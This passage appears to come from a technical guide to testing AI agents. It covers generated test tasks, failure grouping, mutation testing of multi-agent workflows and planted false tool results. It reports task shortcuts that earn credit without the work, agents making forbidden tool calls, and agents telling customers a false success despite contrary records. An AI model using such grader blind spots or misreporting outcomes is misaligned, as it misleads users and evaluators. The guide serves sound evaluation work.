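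Generated tasks are often faulty. Huang and colleagues first checked that a reference solution passed and that doing nothing failed. They also had the model that built the tasks compare the instructions with the grader, in a separate session where it could not change anything. Of 1,451 attempts to build a task, the first check rejected 349 and the review rejected another 638, for a total of 68%. The most common problem was a shortcut that earned credit without the intended work. Without the review, many tasks would have produced misleading failures or passes.

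Fourteen original tasks yielded 347 test environments and 1,244 failures across 22 combinations of model and harness. The failures fell into 565 groups, 536 of which have written descriptions. In one group, the agent transferred a customer to a human but left out the required closing steps. The refund agent could do the same after calling `escalate`, so its team could copy this test without waiting for a complaint. Two people checked 30 of the descriptions against individual failures, accepting 90% of the matches and correctly rejecting 83% of similar but wrong descriptions.

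Many of the explained mistakes did not recur beyond the original task. Of the 119 explanations that reached sibling tests, 94 had at least three siblings. The mistake recurred in at least two thirds of the siblings for 20 explanations, in some but less than two thirds for 26, and in none for 48. A mistake that never recurs may be specific to one unusual task, or it may be rare. With three siblings and three runs of each, a mistake that happens in one run out of ten would not appear 39% of the time.

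The same failures show how much the Good-Turing estimate depends on grouping. With strict requirements for similarity, 627 of 665 groups contained a single failure, so the estimated share of further failures that are new would be more than half. Without the limit on how different a group's members could be, there were only 23 groups, and the estimate would be at most 3%. This lower estimate is less believable because the looser grouping had put hundreds of different mistakes together. Broad categories similarly inflate a coverage figure. The category "incomplete work" contained failures from 163 of the finer groups, yet one test would have marked it as covered.

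A team shouldn't use ProbeAgent's failures to estimate how many new failure modes customers will encounter. ProbeAgent deliberately looks for neglected kinds of task and builds variants of mistakes it has already found, so the mix of failures it finds differs from the mix in live use. Böhme's results with AFL offer some hope that estimates can remain accurate under such a search, but only for predicting what the same search will find next. A team can use generated tasks to discover modes and keep a separate random sample of live failures for the Good-Turing estimate. If a mode from the generated tasks never appears in that sample, it may still be worth testing for when a single occurrence would do serious harm.

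## Planting faults to measure what the tests detect

A coverage report shows which parts of the agent ran during the tests, but not whether the tests would have detected a fault in them. For example, the refund agent's benchmark might grade only the end state and include only customers who are entitled to a full refund. The agent could then call all seven tools and still pass after someone deletes the instruction to check eligibility.

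To find out which faults its tests detect, a team can plant one known fault in the agent, rerun the tests and see whether any fail. The share of planted faults that the tests detect, called the mutation score, averaged only 34% for the harness code of ten widely used agents.

### From one planted fault to a score

1. Run the tests on the unaltered agent and set aside any that already fail, because they can't reveal a new fault.
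2. Make a copy of the agent with one change. Bhardwaj sorts such changes by the component they affect: the prompt, the tools, the model or the context.
3. Log whether the changed part ran and what the agent received from it.
4. Run the same tests several times on the original and on the altered copy, and restore the starting data before each run.
5. Count the fault as detected only if the two sets of results differ by more than repeated runs of the original do.
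6. For each undetected fault, find out whether no input reached it, whether it changed nothing in these tasks, whether the change stayed out of the grader's view, or whether the grader accepted it. Then add the missing input or check.
7. Remove changes that make no difference to what the agent does. Testers call these equivalent mutants, and recognising them usually takes a person.

Ordinary variation between runs can easily look like a detection. If a test fails in one of 20 runs of the original agent and three of 20 runs of the altered one, a gap at least this large in the same direction would occur about 30% of the time even if the fault had no effect. With nine failures in the altered agent, that probability falls to 0.4%. A team can also include an unaltered copy among the altered ones. If the tests "detect" a fault in that copy, the rule for counting detections is too loose.

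Harmless changes are also a useful control. Some of Bhardwaj's prompt changes only replace words with synonyms or reorder sentences, and a good agent should tolerate them. If many tests fail after such a change, either the agent is fragile or the graders are too strict.

### Fourteen kinds of fault in ten workflows

In *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows*, Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026) planted faults in the ten workflows whose coverage they had measured earlier. They did this by altering each workflow's specification, which lists its agents, tools, permissions and handoffs.

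| Family | Planted faults |
|---|---|
| Handoffs | Remove a handoff, redirect it to another agent, reverse it, or add one that shouldn't exist |
| Tools | Take away an allowed tool, swap it for another, make it return errors or malformed results, or rename it |
| Restrictions | Turn a restriction into a permission, turn a permission into a restriction, or delete a restriction without granting permission |
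| Agents and instructions | Remove an agent, swap two agents' instructions, or delete an agent's instructions |

These 14 kinds of fault produced 1,873 altered versions with one change each. To limit the cost, Kahani and Bagherzadeh capped the number of versions for each kind of fault in each workflow, which left 1,084. They ran each version only on the tests linked to the changed part, and ran every test three times. The whole experiment took 29,601 runs with GPT-4.1-mini.

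They used three criteria for detection:

- *Changed coordination*: the set of tools used, blocked calls or handoffs differs from the original.
- *Changed outcome or steps*: the agent refuses or reports that it can't do something it did before, or the order of its steps changes.
- *Forbidden tool call*: the altered agent successfully uses a tool that the original specification forbids.

For coordination and outcome, a test detected a fault if at least two of its three runs on the altered version differed from the typical run of the original. A test can detect a fault by one criterion and miss it by the other. For example, if the airline's lookup tool starts to return an error, the agent may still call it, so its coordination looks unchanged, but the outcome changes because the agent can no longer answer the customer.

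Kahani and Bagherzadeh compared four test suites. The developer-style suite covers agents within two handoffs of the start and the tools those agents may use. The random suite contains 10% of all possible test items. For each agent, the task-success suite has one test that reaches it and, if the agent has tools, one test for one of them. The structural suite covers every agent, allowed tool, restriction and handoff. The first three suites are simple imitations of common practice, and no developer wrote them for these workflows.

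| Suite | Handoffs | Tools | Restrictions | Agents and instructions | All faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer-style | 66.5% | 92.5% | 58.4% | 61.5% | 71.7% |
| Random | 42.0% | 62.7% | 41.2% | 47.0% | 48.8% |
| Task-success | 52.7% | 66.7% | 46.2% | 59.0% | 56.0% |
| Structural | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The table shows detection by changed coordination. Detection by outcome or steps was almost the same, at 72.5% for the developer-style suite. Detection by forbidden calls was lower, at 55.9% for the developer-style suite, 50.3% for the task-success suite and 40.1% for the random suite.

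When a tool returned errors or malformed results, the developer-style suite detected 73% of the faults by outcome or steps, because it tries every tool allowed to the agents near the start. The task-success suite tries only one tool per agent and detected 26%. The three ordinary suites detected only 27–38% of deleted instructions, but the developer-style and task-success suites detected every removed agent.

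### The perfect score and the restrictions that changed nothing

The structural suite scored 100% because Kahani and Bagherzadeh counted only faults that at least one linked test from the full set could detect, and the structural suite contains the full set. They therefore present it as a reference point for the smaller suites. Of the 1,084 versions with changed coordination, they counted 983. If they had counted all 1,084, the structural suite would have scored 91% and the developer-style suite 65%. Some of the other 101 versions may behave just like the original, in which case no test should detect them.

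The lowest detection rates, 19–28% by outcome or steps, were for restrictions deleted without granting permission. The agent still had no permission to call the tool, and none of these altered versions led to a forbidden call. The fault was latent, meaning that it could do harm only after some further change. Tests could detect it only indirectly, presumably because an attempted call no longer left the usual record of a blocked call.

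Turning a restriction into a permission is a better test of security, because the forbidden call then succeeds. The ordinary suites detected 49–62% of these faults by outcome or steps. The forbidden-call criterion is stricter because it requires the agent to make the call, so the same tests can score lower with a model that attempts fewer forbidden actions. Kahani and Bagherzadeh note that the ordinary suites would score zero on this criterion if the model never attempted a forbidden action unasked. Covering a restriction and reliably detecting these faults both require a test that directly requests the forbidden action.

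Chance may also have raised some of the scores. If an unaltered agent departs from its typical sequence of steps in 20% of runs, at least two of three runs will differ from that sequence 10.4% of the time. With ten such tests, the chance of at least one false detection is 67%. Kahani and Bagherzadeh acknowledge that individual detections can be accidental, but they don't report comparing the original agent with itself. The structural suite also ranked first and the random suite last in a smaller pilot, so the ranking is more reliable than the percentages.

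### Whether the fault reached the agent

An undetected fault is evidence of weak tests only if the fault took effect. Results need even more careful interpretation when the planted fault is meant to test the agent instead, for example to see whether it copes with a faulty tool. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) examined what such a test can show by planting false information in tool results on τ-bench's airline and retail tasks. It tested each model only on tasks that the model had already solved without the fault. The false information reached the agent in 1,189 of 1,191 runs.

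In one kind of fault, the airline's tool reports that it has changed a reservation when it has not. One agent might reread the reservation, see the old flight, and ignore that evidence by telling the customer that the flight has changed. Another might make the same false claim without rereading the reservation.

In the main comparison, agents relied on the false success message in 101 of 141 runs. They had already seen evidence contradicting the message in 17 of those runs, saw it afterwards in 27, and never saw it in 57. All 101 runs support the claim that false tool results spread into agents' actions and replies, but only the 17 support the claim that agents disregard evidence.

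DeepSeek V4 Pro relied on the false message in all 30 runs and never saw the contradicting record, so its 100% failure rate doesn't show how it treats conflicting evidence. GPT-5.6 Luna saw the record before using the information in all 29 of its runs, and relied on the false message in one. A small change to the interface also made the agents look much less reliable. When He and colleagues removed a cue to reread the reservation, the number of runs in which the agent saw the record in time fell from 54 of 115 to zero, and the number in which it relied on the false message rose from 76 to all 115.

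He and colleagues also required that the agent could have found valid contradicting evidence with its normal tools before using the false information. A related record isn't always enough, since a list of a product's available colours doesn't show that an order has the wrong colour until the agent knows which version the customer bought. Similarly, if `issue_refund` returns "ok" without paying and none of the refund agent's other tools shows payments, the agent can't discover the fault, though a check of the ledger can.

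Graders can confuse a faulty tool with a faulty agent. In 20 runs, the agent received false information but did not rely on it, and a model judge that knew what to look for still flagged 16 of them. These flags are useful for finding faults in the system, but they are false alarms if the aim is to find faults that the agent handled badly. AgentEval had the opposite problem, because its judge passed runs in which the agent had worked around a faulty tool. Lin and colleagues also planted faults directly in 89 saved conversations, and the judge detected faults in an average of 74.3 of them. This tests the judge separately from the customer messages, because the fault is certain to be in what the judge reads.

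### How closely planted faults resemble real ones

The best evidence comes from ordinary software. In *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014) studied 357 real faults that developers had repaired in five Java programs. For each fault, they took a set of tests that missed it and added a test that exposed it. For 73% of the real faults, the added test also detected planted faults that the other tests had missed, so they counted these real faults as coupled to planted ones.

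Just and colleagues judged that 32 of the remaining 95 faults would need new or stronger kinds of planted fault, and that no obvious kind could represent the other 63. Most of the 63 were wrong algorithms, which developers had to rewrite or modify. In another case, a program multiplied two numbers to check whether either was zero, which fails when both are so small that the computer rounds their product to zero. The refund agent's trouble with requests about several items may be similarly hard to plant, because it arose when the team never prepared the agent for such requests, not when someone broke a working part.

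Just and colleagues also found that test sets with higher mutation scores tended to detect more real faults, even after they controlled for code coverage. But they did not control for the number of tests, and larger sets tend to detect more of both planted and real faults. *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?* (Papadakis, Shin and colleagues, 2018) compared sets of the same size, and the correlation between mutation score and real fault detection fell from mostly 0.35–0.75 to about 0.05–0.20. One reason may be that less than 1% of the planted faults behaved like the real fault, so the score mostly measures detection of irrelevant faults.

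Even so, high mutation scores were useful. For 138 of 231 real faults in Java programs and 59 of 68 in C programs, the highest-scoring 10% of equal-sized test sets were more likely to detect the fault than randomly chosen sets of that size. A team can therefore use planted faults to improve its tests, but shouldn't treat the score as the share of real faults the tests would catch. Size also affects the comparison of the four workflow suites. For the airline, the structural suite has 13 tests, the task-success suite five and the random suite about one, so their scores partly reflect how many tests they contain.

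Planted faults can be harder or easier to detect than real ones. Andrews (2005) concluded that automatically generated faults resembled real ones, while faults planted by hand seemed harder to detect. In the simulated support desk, the step judge caught planted early stops far more often than natural ones.

There is still little evidence on agents. *DataTrace* (2026) compares planted faults with real incidents in data systems that agents had to diagnose. Three models ranked in the same order on both, but GPT-5 identified the cause of 43% of the planted faults and 70% of the real ones. The two sets had no fault types in common. Almost all the real incidents involved wrong logic that produced no error message, while the planted ones also included structural faults with visible errors. The comparison covers only ten real incidents, and the faults were in the data systems, not in the agents.

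*Aegis* (2025) offers more favourable but less direct evidence. It converts the text of agents' traces into numerical representations and compares the average for each set of traces. Traces with planted errors were about as far from a benchmark of real failures (0.521) as two real benchmarks were from each other (0.490). But traces can use similar language and still contain different faults, so this doesn't show that the same tests would detect planted and real faults.

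A team can make its planted faults more realistic by bringing back faults it has already repaired. Just and colleagues did this by reversing developers' fixes, and the refund agent's team could do it by restoring its old parser. A new team could draw on *Understanding Bugs in Modern Agentic Frameworks* (2026), which classifies repaired bugs by symptom, cause, component and trigger. Some faults, like the harness bugs that Chen and colleagues collected from Codex and other projects, appear only after a particular model output. To plant such a fault, a tester has to restore the old harness code and supply that output in a test.

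### What a second set of tests adds

Planted faults also show how much different methods overlap in the faults they detect. In the following constructed example, the refund agent's team plants five faults and runs three sets of tests on each. The first set runs benchmark tasks and compares the end state with the correct result. The second runs `lookup_order` and `issue_refund` together from a script and checks the ledger. The third applies rules to the traces of the benchmark tasks, requiring that every tool call the model requested was executed and that an eligibility check came before every refund.

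| Planted fault (constructed results) | Benchmark tasks | Scripted tool tests | Trace rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| `lookup_order` returns cents | Detected | Detected | Missed |
| `issue_refund` returns "ok" without paying | Detected | Detected | Missed |
| The harness drops the second tool call | Missed | Missed | Detected |
| The instruction to check eligibility is missing | Missed | Missed | Detected |
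| The agent stores customers' rumours as facts | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| *Share detected alone* | 40% | 40% | 40% |

Each set detects two of the five faults, so their individual scores are equal. Their combined scores are not:

| Sets used together (constructed results) | Share detected |
|---|---|
| Benchmark tasks and scripted tool tests | 40% |
| Benchmark tasks and trace rules | 80% |
| Scripted tool tests and trace rules | 80% |
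| All three | 80% |

For two sets A and B, the combined share is

D(A or B) = D(A) + D(B) − D(A and B)

The benchmark tasks and scripted tests detect the same two faults, so together they still detect 40% of the faults. The benchmark tasks and trace rules detect no faults in common, so together they detect 80%. A team that knew only the individual scores might assume that the sets miss faults independently and estimate 1 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 64% for any pair, which is wrong for all three pairs here.

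If the team has the benchmark tasks, adding the trace rules helps more than adding the scripted tests. After that, a test with two conversations would help most, because none of the three sets can detect the stored rumour, and more single-conversation tasks graded on the end state would not detect it either.

The scripted tests may still be worth keeping. They run without a model, so the team can repeat them after every code change, and a failure can be traced directly to the two tools. The tests may also catch real faults unlike any of these five. Just and colleagues warn that a test suite can detect fewer real faults after tests are removed, even if its mutation score stays the same.
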